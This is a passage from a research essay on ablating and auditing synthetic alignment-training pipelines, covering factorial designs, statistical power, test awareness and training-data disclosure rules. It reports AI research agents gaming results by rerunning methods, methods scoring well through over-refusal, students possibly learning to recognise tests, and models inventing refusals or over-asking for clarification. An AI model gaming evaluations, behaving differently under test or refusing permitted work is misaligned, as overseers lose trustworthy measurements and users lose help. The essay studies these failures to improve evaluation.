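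It isn't clear how far this carries over to advice. The constitution leaves room for judgement, so advice can't simply be marked right or wrong as a sum can, and a rewriter gets no signal that its version is better. Song cites research by Huang and colleagues showing that, even on reasoning problems, models can't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse.

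The alignment experiments also suggest that good judging isn't enough. Bai and colleagues got better answers from revision even when the critiques were inaccurate. In the CLAIR study, the same model served as judge and reviser, and its revisions produced better data than its judgments when training used both answers. If Anthropic's rewrite works because of the judging, then choosing the best of several drafts should come close to 1%, but nobody has reported trying this on the advice data.

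### Repairing the weakest link

A stage may contribute the most because it fixes the worst part of the data. The unguided honeypot answers contained the right decision but weak reasons for it, so guidance helped a lot. Reviewing the advice prompts changed almost nothing because they were already good enough, but the drafts evidently were not. If so, a step that is essential in one pipeline can be useless in another.

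Epifano's data supports the idea that rewriting individual answers achieves more where the answers are worse. In one experiment, correcting the quarter of the bad medical answers that a judge rated most harmful lowered the misalignment rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter (95% interval 1.5 to 5.5 points).

This explanation can fit any result after the fact, because whichever stage turns out to matter can be said to have fixed the weakest part of the data. It becomes a prediction only if someone rates the prompts, the drafts and their explanations before training, and says which stage should contribute most. The difficult-advice drafts would be a hard test, since a rater might well have found nothing seriously wrong with them.

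### Stronger teachers

Lowet and Kurzeja's results with Claude Opus 5 suggest that a newer teacher model can write in one attempt what Claude Sonnet 4 needed two to produce. If so, the rewrite becomes redundant. The constitution is not redundant in the same way, because Opus 5 produced harmful training data when it worked from a handbook without values.

Private reasoning before an answer may provide some of the benefit of a rewrite. Anthropic generated its advice data with extended thinking off, while Qwen wrote SIGMA's deliberative alignment answers with reasoning on and so could reconsider before answering. That might be why a single attempt was enough for Qwen but not for Claude Sonnet 4. An easy test would be to let Claude think before drafting and leave those thoughts out of the training data.

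A rewrite stage can also stop helping while the drafts still have faults. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder for them to correct, while weaker models make shallow errors that they fix easily. If that holds for ethical advice, removing the rewrite from a strong teacher's pipeline might change nothing because the teacher can't detect the faults left in its drafts. Having a different model of similar strength do the rewriting would help distinguish this from a case where the drafts had no faults left to fix. If its rewrites produced a better student, the drafts still had faults.

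## How to run a credible ablation

If a rewrite helps only when the draft needs one, its measured value depends on the rest of the pipeline. An experimenter therefore has to decide which versions of the pipeline to compare before choosing sample sizes or statistical tests.

### Removing, adding or trying every combination

Suppose a pipeline has two optional stages, a rewrite and a filter, and that training on each version of the data gives these invented misalignment rates:

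| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| **No rewrite** | 22% | 4% |
| **Rewrite** | 4% | 1% |

A removal experiment starts from the full pipeline and takes out one stage at a time. Here, removing either of the two stages raises the rate from 1% to 4%, so each gets credit for 3 points. An addition experiment starts with neither stage and adds one at a time. Adding either stage lowers the rate from 22% to 4%, so each gets credit for 18 points. The full pipeline improves the rate by 21 points, but the removal credits add up to 6 and the addition credits to 36. The two stages mostly do the same job, so either one adds little when the other is present.

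The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that dates from 1953, divides the 21 points exactly. It averages a stage's contribution over every order in which someone could add the stages. For $k$ stages, with $v(S)$ as the drop in misalignment from using the set of stages $S$, the credit for stage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

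Two stages can be added in two orders. The rewrite contributes 18 points if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 10.5 points. The filter's credit is also 10.5 points.

But a different pipeline could produce the same Shapley credits. If the rate were 21% with either stage alone and 1% with both, removal would credit each stage with 20 points, addition with 1, and Shapley again with 10.5. Dropping one stage would then raise the rate by 20 points, compared with only 3 in the first pipeline. The interaction, calculated as in the cheese experiment, is +15 points (1 − 4 − 4 + 22) in the first pipeline, where the stages overlap, and −19 in the second, where each stage does little without the other. Anyone who publishes Shapley credits should therefore publish the four rates too.

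Removing one component at a time can hide overlap between components. *ModelLens* (2026), a system for choosing among AI models, uses each model's name and description as inputs. Either input helps a lot alone but adds less when the other is present. The two methods can also disagree about which component matters most. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) split the setup to each of 61 theorems into six parts and had a model guess the theorem. Removing the conditions and constraints hurt the most, but when the model got only one part, descriptions of the mathematical objects were the most useful, with a score of 0.457 against 0.348 for the constraints.

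A full factorial design, which tries every combination, gives all of these answers at once. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five AI agent components, including tools, memory and planning. None of those runs required training, but in a data pipeline each combination needs its own dataset and student model. The number of combinations also doubles with each optional stage, so six stages would require 64.

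A fractional design needs fewer runs than testing every combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that no component's average effect is confounded with an interaction between two components. However, these pairwise interactions are confounded with one another, so an experimenter may detect an interaction without knowing which pair causes it. The team also ran the combination it predicted would do best, because the chosen 8 didn't include it. For most disputes about alignment data, it is probably better to vary only the two or three stages in dispute and run all four or eight combinations.

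Switching parts off inside one trained model is a poor substitute for retraining. *TopoSHAP* (2026) compared the two approaches on neural networks with six removable components, training all 64 combinations with three seeds each. The Shapley values from switching parts off had a correlation of only 0.23 with those from retraining. Some of the properties that make Shapley values attractive can also fail when a language model's answers vary between runs, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out. A simple precaution is to estimate each combination's rate once, from many runs, and reuse that estimate in every comparison.

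### What to hold equal

Removing a stage usually changes more than the stage. The table lists six quantities that can shift without anyone intending it.

| Quantity | How a stage can change it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A filter drops the hardest ones | Use only prompts that survive in every arm |
| Examples | A filter leaves fewer | Draw the same number from each pool |
| Tokens | Rewrites are often longer | Repeat the comparison with equal totals |
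| Answer length | A rewriter adds explanation | Give every writer the same length target |
| Teacher model | A later step uses a better model | Fix the model version and sampling settings |
| Generation compute | A rewrite is a second attempt | Give the control a second attempt as well |

*ExecVerify* (2026), a method for training models to reason about what a program will do, controls for dataset size when testing its difficulty filter. It compares training on 15,000 examples from the filtered pool with training on 15,000 from the unfiltered pool, using the same training method for each. If the sample sizes had differed, any difference in results could have come from dataset size rather than the filter.

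An ablation often can't hold everything equal at once. Suppose 5,000 drafts average 400 tokens each and their rewrites average 600. With the same prompts, the rewrite arm gets 3 million tokens and the draft arm 2 million. Matching the tokens would take 7,500 drafts, and then the prompts would differ. Repeating some of the drafts keeps the prompts the same, but the student then sees those examples twice. None of these comparisons is convincing alone, but if the rewrites do better in all three by a similar margin, the quantity of data doesn't explain the gain.

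A control can also remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate. A filter may help partly by changing the mix of prompts, and an experimenter who trains only on prompts that remain in every arm will miss that benefit. The experimenter can address this by running the comparison with and without this restriction and reporting the difference.

Sampling settings are easy to overlook, but they can change what a student learns from the same teacher. In experiments on subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly when the teacher always chose its most likely next token, while a preference for eagles passed more strongly with more random sampling. If two arms use the same teacher at different settings, a difference in their results may come from the settings rather than the stage being tested.

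### Placebo and opposite-content arms

A placebo arm goes through the same steps without the ingredient under test. For the constitutional rewrite, the placebo could be a second model call that improves the answer without seeing the constitution, or one that reads an equally long document about something else. If the misalignment rate were 19% with drafts, 12% with placebo rewrites and 1% with constitutional ones, the second pass would account for 7 points of the reduction and the principles for 11. Liu used a similar control, matched for length, and found that extra agent components did not do harm merely by making the prompt longer.

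An inert placebo for alignment data is hard to make because a well-behaved teacher model's values affect any text it rewrites. If the placebo works as well as the real data, the constitution may be unnecessary, or the teacher may have already learned it during its own training. Using a teacher with no alignment training would help distinguish between these explanations.

An opposite-content arm uses the same steps but reverses the values in the training data. OpenAI ran one with documents about badly behaved AI systems, but had no placebo arm with documents on an unrelated subject. Interpreting the result requires both arms. If the good and the opposite content both beat the placebo, training on the subject helps regardless of the values taught. If the opposite content does worse than the placebo, the student is learning those values. Because the opposite-content arm requires deliberately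 bad training data, the student should be a small model that nobody will release.

### The number of test runs

To compare two misalignment rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of independent test runs in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 1% and 2%, the sum in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so $n$ is about 2,300.

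| True rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 1% and 19% | 40 |
| 1% and 4% | 420 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 19% and 22% | 2,800 |

The run count in the first row is slightly low because the approximation is rough when less than one failure is expected in one arm, so 50 runs would be safer. The count in the last row is twice the roughly 1,400 runs at which an observed gap of 3 points just becomes significant. With only 1,400 runs, an experimenter would miss a real 3-point gap half the time.

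In the invented factorial, 50 runs per arm would be enough to detect the 18-point addition effects, but detecting the 3-point removal effects would take 420 runs per arm. A team with 100 runs per arm might report that removing either stage makes no difference, conclude that it needs neither, and drop both, which would return the misalignment rate to 22%.

These numbers assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one story are not independent evidence about misbehaviour in general. If stories account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes and each has $r$ runs, the effective number of runs is the total divided by $1 + (r-1)\rho$. With $\rho$ at 5%, 2,300 runs are equivalent to about 390 independent runs if they are divided among 23 stories, and about 1,600 if they are divided among 230. Writing more stories is usually a better use of money than rerunning the old ones.

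In LaHue and colleagues' ablation, the largest removal effect had a 95% interval that excluded zero, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.055) after they corrected for making six comparisons. They made this correction because the more stages someone removes, the more likely it is that one will look important by chance. Their 61 theorems also came from only 12 papers, so they repeated the analysis with one average per paper, and the p-value was 0.105.

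### Repeating the data and the training

Even a million test runs would only measure one student very precisely. Generating the data again would give different scenarios and answers, and training again on the same data would give a different model. If an arm has $G$ separately generated datasets, $T$ students per dataset and $n$ test runs per student, the variance of its average rate is approximately

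$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{GT} + \frac{p(1-p)}{GTn},$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the spread between datasets and $\sigma_t$ the spread between students trained on the same dataset. More test runs shrink only the last term.

Suppose the true average is 5%, datasets vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and training adds no further variation. With one dataset and 1,000 runs, the standard error is 3.1 points. Using ten times as many runs lowers it only to 3.0, while dividing the original 1,000 runs among six datasets lowers it to 1.4.

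Nief and colleagues provide the best evidence about which spread is larger. They found that the generation seed explained most of the variation in subliminal learning and the training seed much less. They tested each student with 5,000 answers, so the variation wasn't due to too little testing. For most experiments, they generated data with six seeds. A team that instead trained six students on one dataset would have seen fairly similar results and become much too confident in them.

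Subliminal learning is an unusually fragile effect, and datasets of ethical advice may vary less in their effect on a student than lists of random-looking numbers do. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for an alignment pipeline. Until someone does, it is safer to spend a limited budget on new datasets with one student each, and to train a second student on one or two of them to check that $\sigma_t$ is small. Each new dataset should have new scenarios as well as new answers, since a result that holds for one set of dilemmas may not hold for another.

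### Choosing what to measure

An experimenter who measures only the misalignment rate will favour any stage that makes the student model refuse more often. When Zhang and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning, its power-seeking score on InstrumentalEval fell from 56.6% to 17.1%, but they attribute the fall to more frequent refusals. On Agentic Misalignment, the same change made Qwen slightly worse.

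Every arm therefore needs a test of usefulness and a test of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. SIGMA's students rarely over-refused. Their refusal rate on XSTest, a set of such requests, was 1.2% before training, 0.8% after SFT and 1.6% after RL. Finding no significant loss of usefulness is weak evidence if the test is small, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and use enough questions to detect it.

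Awareness of being tested is harder to control, and both OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues leave it for future work. A judge model can mark transcripts where a student mentions suspecting a test, and the experimenter can compare how often this happens in each arm. Discarding the marked transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because training may have changed which runs get marked, and a student may also suspect a test without mentioning it. It would help to write each dilemma in two versions, one plausible and one obviously artificial. If a stage improves behaviour only in the artificial version, the student has probably learned to recognise tests.

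The main outcome should be measured in situations unlike both the training data and the cases the team used while designing the pipeline. Released models usually go through a lot of RL after their alignment data, and the worse arm can catch up during that RL. During RL that contained no safety training, all three models in OpenAI's experiment improved on every chat test except blackmail. Every arm should therefore go through the same later RL and be tested before, during and after it.

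The choice of test can change how the stages rank by contribution. Liu's Shapley values for an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B are an example. The tests included HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, and GSM8K, which has school math problems.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
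| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Reflection, in which the agent assesses its own work after each step, is almost useless on the first test but is the second most valuable component on the other. Its effect also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount.

The effect of removing a pipeline stage can depend on the test. *SynSym* (2026) generates text for training models to recognise psychiatric symptoms. Removing the stage that writes each symptom in two styles hurt performance badly on one test set and improved it slightly on another. Removing the stage that expands on each symptom did the reverse. Similarly, SIGMA's refinement greatly reduced blackmail but didn't lower the harm score on AgentHarm. A team should therefore name its main test before training and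 publish the results of all the others too.

### Automated researchers

A factorial design with repeated datasets can easily need 30 or more student models, which used to be a good reason not to run one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that work at about this scale every day. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and propose ways to reduce failures such as sycophancy and deception in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They produced 1,601 methods for ten failures. Each attempt trains a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and each agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run.

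At half an hour per student, training on four combinations with six datasets each would take 12 GPU-hours, and all 16 combinations of four stages would take 48. Generating the data and testing the students would add to the cost, perhaps by more than the training itself. Small students may also respond differently from large ones, but Chen and colleagues used the approach on a larger model too, having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. For a large developer, cost is no longer a convincing reason to train only one student per arm.

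In one experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change to reduce sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model. With SFT and any data the agents liked, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. This rose to 18.7% when they could also pull the student's token probabilities towards those of a copy of the model, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. On this evidence, the training method mattered much more than the data. However, the rules barred data from stronger models, and each restriction had only one run.

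They acknowledge that weakness in another ablation, which removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as their shared forum. The differences between conditions were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same condition. Fast experiments are useful here only if researchers use the time they save to repeat each condition.

The larger risk is tuning to the benchmark. When a team of agents worked on a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Refusing more was another way to score well. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

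Selection also inflates the winner's score. Each reported method was the best of roughly 150, and some of its lead was luck. In an independent audit for deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the rankings. Some agents exploited this luck deliberately, and 26 of the 39 attempts at cheating consisted of rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. Liu's results show similar inflation without any cheating. The tool-only agent scored 0.284 in the first full set of runs but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds.

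If agents spend 150 attempts improving the full pipeline and then remove a stage without adjusting anything else, the full pipeline has an unfair advantage. Each arm should get the same number of attempts, or the team should fix every setting before comparing any arms. Chen and colleagues have a good rule that each agent must write up its method before seeing a result and can't change the text afterwards. The team also needs a final test that nobody has used to choose anything.

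### A minimal design for the rewrite question

A five-arm ablation of Anthropic's rewrite would separate the main explanations. All five arms use the same prompts and teacher, and those that include the constitution use the same section of it.

| Arm | Constitution in view while drafting | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | Yes | None |
| C | No | Rewrite with the constitution |
| D | Yes | Rewrite with the constitution |
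| E | Yes | Rewrite without the constitution |

Arms A to D are a full factorial of guidance and rewriting, and E is the placebo. The difference between B and E measures the effect of the second pass, and the difference between E and D measures what the constitution adds to that pass. Comparing C with B shows how repairing an unguided draft differs from writing a guided one.

1. Choose a student whose misalignment rate is far enough from zero to show an improvement. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it.
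2. Write down the main test, the smallest difference that would matter, and a prediction for each arm.
3. Generate six separate sets of scenarios, and produce all five kinds of answer for each set. Ask the drafter and both rewriters for the same length.
4. Train one student per arm on each set, with identical settings. That makes 30 students, or about 15 GPU-hours at the pace of the automated researchers.
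5. Test each student 400 times, with ten runs on each of 40 unfamiliar stories, and give it the tests of usefulness, over-refusal and test awareness.
6. Compare the arms within each set of scenarios, then average the six differences.
7. Put the students from B, D and E through the same later RL and test them again.

Each arm gets 2,400 test runs, but statistical power is limited mainly by having only six sets of scenarios. If the gap between two arms varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 3 points, the design has 80% power to detect an average gap of a little over 4 points. That is more than enough to detect an effect like Anthropic's 18 points, but far too little to distinguish 1% from 2%.

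The length target makes the design stricter than Anthropic's original procedure, which had no stated limit. If D still brings the rate close to 1%, longer answers were not the reason for the improvement. If D stays near 19%, the next step is to repeat D without the target, because the rewrite may have helped by adding explanation.

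## What the findings mean for auditing data generation

A researcher needs the prompts, drafts and rewrites behind a dataset to run an ablation like this one. An outside auditor may get only the finished examples, which don't show how the developer made them.

In the power-grid conversation that Anthropic published, for example, Claude declines to name a threshold. The finished text doesn't show whether the unpublished draft recommended 20% or also declined.

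Context distillation deletes the teacher's guidance by design, and Google DeepMind deliberately deletes its system prompts, so missing records aren't a sign of bad faith. The records developers keep can also be misleading. An auditor would probably flag Anthropic's instruction to be ruthless as dangerous, although including it in the training prompts made the training more effective.

Checking the assistant's decisions is not enough to audit the data. Anthropic's honeypot datasets with and without guidance contained equally good decisions but had very different effects on the student models trained on them.

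A filtered dataset also doesn't show how often the teacher failed. Suppose two developers each train on 10,000 well-behaved answers, but one sampled 10,500 answers to get them and the other sampled 100,000. The second developer's teacher misbehaved 90% of the time, and its surviving answers probably come from the easier scenarios. Those answers might also pass on some of the teacher's other traits to the model trained on them, as in subliminal learning, though that effect seems fragile.

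### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | Can anyone recreate it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher model, version and sampling settings for each step | Whether a different or stronger model wrote part of the data | No |
| Every prompt, including deleted guidance and the section of the constitution used | What shaped each answer | Only if the developer kept old versions |
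| Drafts, rewrites and rejected answers | What rewriting and filtering changed | No, because sampling again gives different text |
| Filter rules and rejection rates | How often the teacher failed, and on which scenarios | Yes, from the rules and the rejected answers |
| Training mixture | What other data could explain the result, and what the data lacks | Usually, from training logs |
| Ablation results, including null ones | Which stages the developer has evidence for | Yes, by rerunning them with the other records |

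Since the experiments disagree about which stage matters most, an auditor should give priority to records that nobody can recreate and that the auditor can use to test several views at once. By that standard, the most valuable record is a complete log of the calls to the teacher model, with the exact input, output, model version and settings of each. Such a log contains the first three records in the table, and an auditor can count rejections from it.

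An auditor with the log could train one small student model on the drafts and another on the rewrites. This would repeat Anthropic's most important ablation without the developer's help. Adding the rejected answers back to the training data would test the effect of the filter. If the teacher model is still available, the auditor could also calculate how much the deleted guidance changed the probability of each answer.

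Storage is not a serious obstacle. At about four characters per token, the difficult-advice dataset takes roughly 12 megabytes, and a full set of drafts would add about the same amount. SIGMA's 228,000 sampled answers would take about 0.9 gigabytes if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.

Auditors should check the training mixture next, because what is missing from the data can change a model as much as anything in it. Google DeepMind's synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and when the team trained on them without ordinary chat data, the model sometimes became worse at using tools. A model that can't use its tools may invent a reason for not acting when a test pressures it to break constraints. An auditor who didn't know about the missing tool calls could easily mistake this for a principled refusal.

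An auditor can ask for ablation results last, since someone can rerun them, but should ask for all of them. If a developer tests 20 useless stages at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look useful. Kutasov and colleagues set a good example by publishing the small effect of their prompt review alongside the large effect of the rewrite. They also acknowledge that they ran most of their experiments on Claude's smaller Haiku and mid-sized Sonnet models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. An auditor of a larger model therefore needs to know which student model each ablation used.

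### Checking for repeated patterns

Some problems in the finished data are visible only to someone who looks at many examples together. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to show "appropriate agency", so it generated conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is underspecified. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

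The team thinks this happens because a dataset full of "if X, then Y" examples can teach a model to always do Y. When every prompt in the data calls for a clarifying question, nothing in the data teaches the student when one is unnecessary.

To catch such patterns before training, the team built a check with three passes:

1. **Scan.** Put several batches of transcripts together and have a language model list the structures, phrases and behaviours that recur within each batch.
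2. **Cluster.** Merge similar findings and keep only those that appeared in more than one scan.
3. **Count.** Turn each remaining pattern into an instruction for a judge model, which counts how often the pattern appears in a larger sample. The judge makes a broad count of loose matches and a strict count of unmistakable ones.

The check also works on documents. The team used it on their early midtraining data and found many stories in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thought these stories gave a muddled signal and told the teacher to avoid them.

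Anthropic tries to prevent some repetition. Its prompt for drafting documents bans seven common names, including Chen, Johnson and Emily, and its guidance for improving advice prompts asks for fewer system prompts that begin with "You are". Rules like these cover only patterns that someone has already noticed, whereas Google DeepMind's scan can find new ones.

The scan is much better at finding common patterns than rare ones. In a batch of 50 transcripts, a pattern present in 20% of the data will appear about ten times. A pattern present in 1% will appear at least twice in only about 9% of batches, so a scan will usually miss it. A rare pattern can still matter if concentrated in one kind of situation, such as conversations about shutdown. An auditor should therefore scan each important topic separately as well as the whole dataset.

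Finding a pattern in the training data doesn't show that it causes a problem. When one of Google DeepMind's models did worse on the test with a deluded client, the check showed that many training answers began by validating the user's feelings. The team thought this was the cause, since an assistant that starts with sympathy can easily go on to accept a false belief.

The team then tested two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data: the emotional validation, and an opening sentence that immediately agrees with or rejects the user's premise. For each pattern, the team removed the examples containing it and trained a new model.

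| Pattern removed from the data | How often the model showed it before | How often it showed it after | Delusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate agreement or disagreement | 52% | 41% | About the same |
| Emotional validation | 26% | 20% | About the same |

The style of both new models changed in the expected direction, but neither confirmed delusions noticeably less often than the model trained on all the synthetic data. All three did much better on this test than a model trained without synthetic data. So the obvious explanation for the poor score was probably wrong, at least in this setup.

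The style also changed fairly little, even though the team had removed every example it flagged. The remaining habit may come from the ordinary chat data, from pretraining, or from examples that the judge missed. An auditor can use the check to decide what to investigate, but needs a retraining experiment before concluding that a pattern causes bad behaviour. The check is useful even when test scores don't change, because a model can pick up a habit that none of the tests measure.

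### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* is unusually open. Kutasov and colleagues publish the full text of every honeypot instruction, the steps of the advice pipeline, much of the guidance for improving prompts, and the prompts for drafting and rewriting documents. They also name the released models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, so readers know which models' test scores to discount.

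The paper leaves out the prompt for the answer rewrite, which it presents as the most important step. It also doesn't include the dataset, any pair of draft and rewritten answers, or the share of examples that each filter rejected. The teacher model is slightly unclear too, because the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 while the appendix refers to "the frontier model at the time". These could be the same model, but a record of the version used at each step would remove the doubt.

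Documents about released models contain far less detail. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 lists synthetic data in the training mix, along with internet text and other datasets. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, ends a list of sources with "AI-generated synthetic data".

A California law on training data has produced little more detail. The overview of sources in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions and left out details the companies consider competitively sensitive.

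### The European Union's template

The European Union has more specific rules. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) provides the official form, which covers all stages of training and explicitly includes alignment and fine-tuning.

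Section 2.5 of the form, on synthetic data, requires a provider to state whether it trained the model on AI-generated text or other material, and in which modalities. The provider must name the general-purpose models that generated the data if they are on the market, and give some information about any others, including its own unreleased models. AI feedback in reinforcement learning counts as synthetic data, but using AI to "clean or enrich" data does not.

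The Commission's examples of enrichment are metadata, depth maps and image descriptions. Rewriting a whole answer seems to go well beyond these, since the student trains directly on the result, but a provider might argue that light editing is cleaning. The distinction matters little in practice because the form has no required field for rewriting.

| Record | Published by Kutasov and colleagues | Required by the European Commission |
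|---|---|---|
| Teacher model | Named, but not for each step | Names of models on the market, some information about others |
| Prompts and guidance | Many, but not the answer-rewrite prompt | No |
| Drafts and rejected answers | No | No |
| Filters | Described, without rejection rates | Only a general account of how the provider removes illegal content |
| Training mixture | Size of the main experimental datasets | One of three size ranges for all text combined |
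| Ablations | Two pipeline steps, one with almost no effect | No |

The size ranges are too broad to reveal anything about alignment data. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and many large models are trained on more than that. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the difficult-advice dataset would make up less than one part in three million.

These gaps are deliberate, because the Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. According to the Commission's notice, the form protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which is almost exactly what an auditor of alignment data needs to know.

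The form is mandatory, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the deadlines. Providers have had to publish a summary since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. For models released before the duty began, providers have until 2 August 2027. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

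Enforcement seems to have encouraged providers to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries, none from a major provider. By early December, the tracker in *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

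The answers about synthetic data vary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators. It adds that specialised internal and third-party models may have written examples for purposes that include safety, but doesn't identify them or explain which model did what. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only types of model, such as large language models, in the field for model names, and adds in the next field that unreleased Anthropic models generated some of the data.

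The AI Accountability Lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), criticises Anthropic for not listing the models. It gives the summary's section on synthetic and other data 51% for transparency and 41% for usefulness. These scores measure how well a provider fills in the form. An auditor could not learn from even a perfect score whether the teacher had a constitution in its context or whether anyone rewrote the answers.

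### Confidentiality and training to the audit

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some of this private. A small alignment dataset is cheap to generate once someone knows the recipe, so the prompts and filter rules account for most of its commercial value. A rival that obtained them could skip months of experiments.

For alignment data, though, copying by rivals is partly a benefit, since it could make their models safer. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other frontier developers will use similar methods. Their publication shows that a company can release many of its prompts and remain competitive, and OpenAI's summary shows the same for the names of teacher models. Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason to withhold prompts and teacher names from the public, but a better reason to withhold complete logs, which could reveal a developer's whole method.

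An auditor can see those logs without publishing them. The Commission can already evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and these powers could support such audits. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Regulators could ask for drafts and rejection rates in the same way, although the public form doesn't require them.

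Another danger is that developers will train models on data similar to an audit's tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Publication alone can spoil a test, because later models' pretraining data may include descriptions of it. The team used models pretrained before Anthropic published the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have described those scenarios, but developers of newer models can't assume this.

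The same thing can happen with checks on the data. If auditors published a list of suspicious patterns, a developer could filter them out and pass. This might achieve little. In Google DeepMind's retraining experiment, removing emotional validation changed the model's style but not how often it confirmed delusions. Requiring a particular stage would be no better, because a developer could add a rewrite step to satisfy the auditor even if its teacher's first drafts were already just as good.

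The secrecy should therefore apply mainly to the auditor's tests, which the auditor should choose after the developer has finished its training data, so the dates of both matter. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test related to the training. A developer could make such dates easier to check by publishing a hash of its logs when training begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changes if anyone edits the file, so the developer could later prove that the logs were the originals without having revealed their contents earlier.

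Auditors also don't need to read the whole dataset. They could pick 100 finished examples at random and ask the developer to trace each one back through its rewrite, draft, guidance and scenario, on the developer's premises if necessary. If all 100 traces are complete, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the dataset lacks a proper record. If several fail, the developer probably can't explain how it made the rest of the data either.
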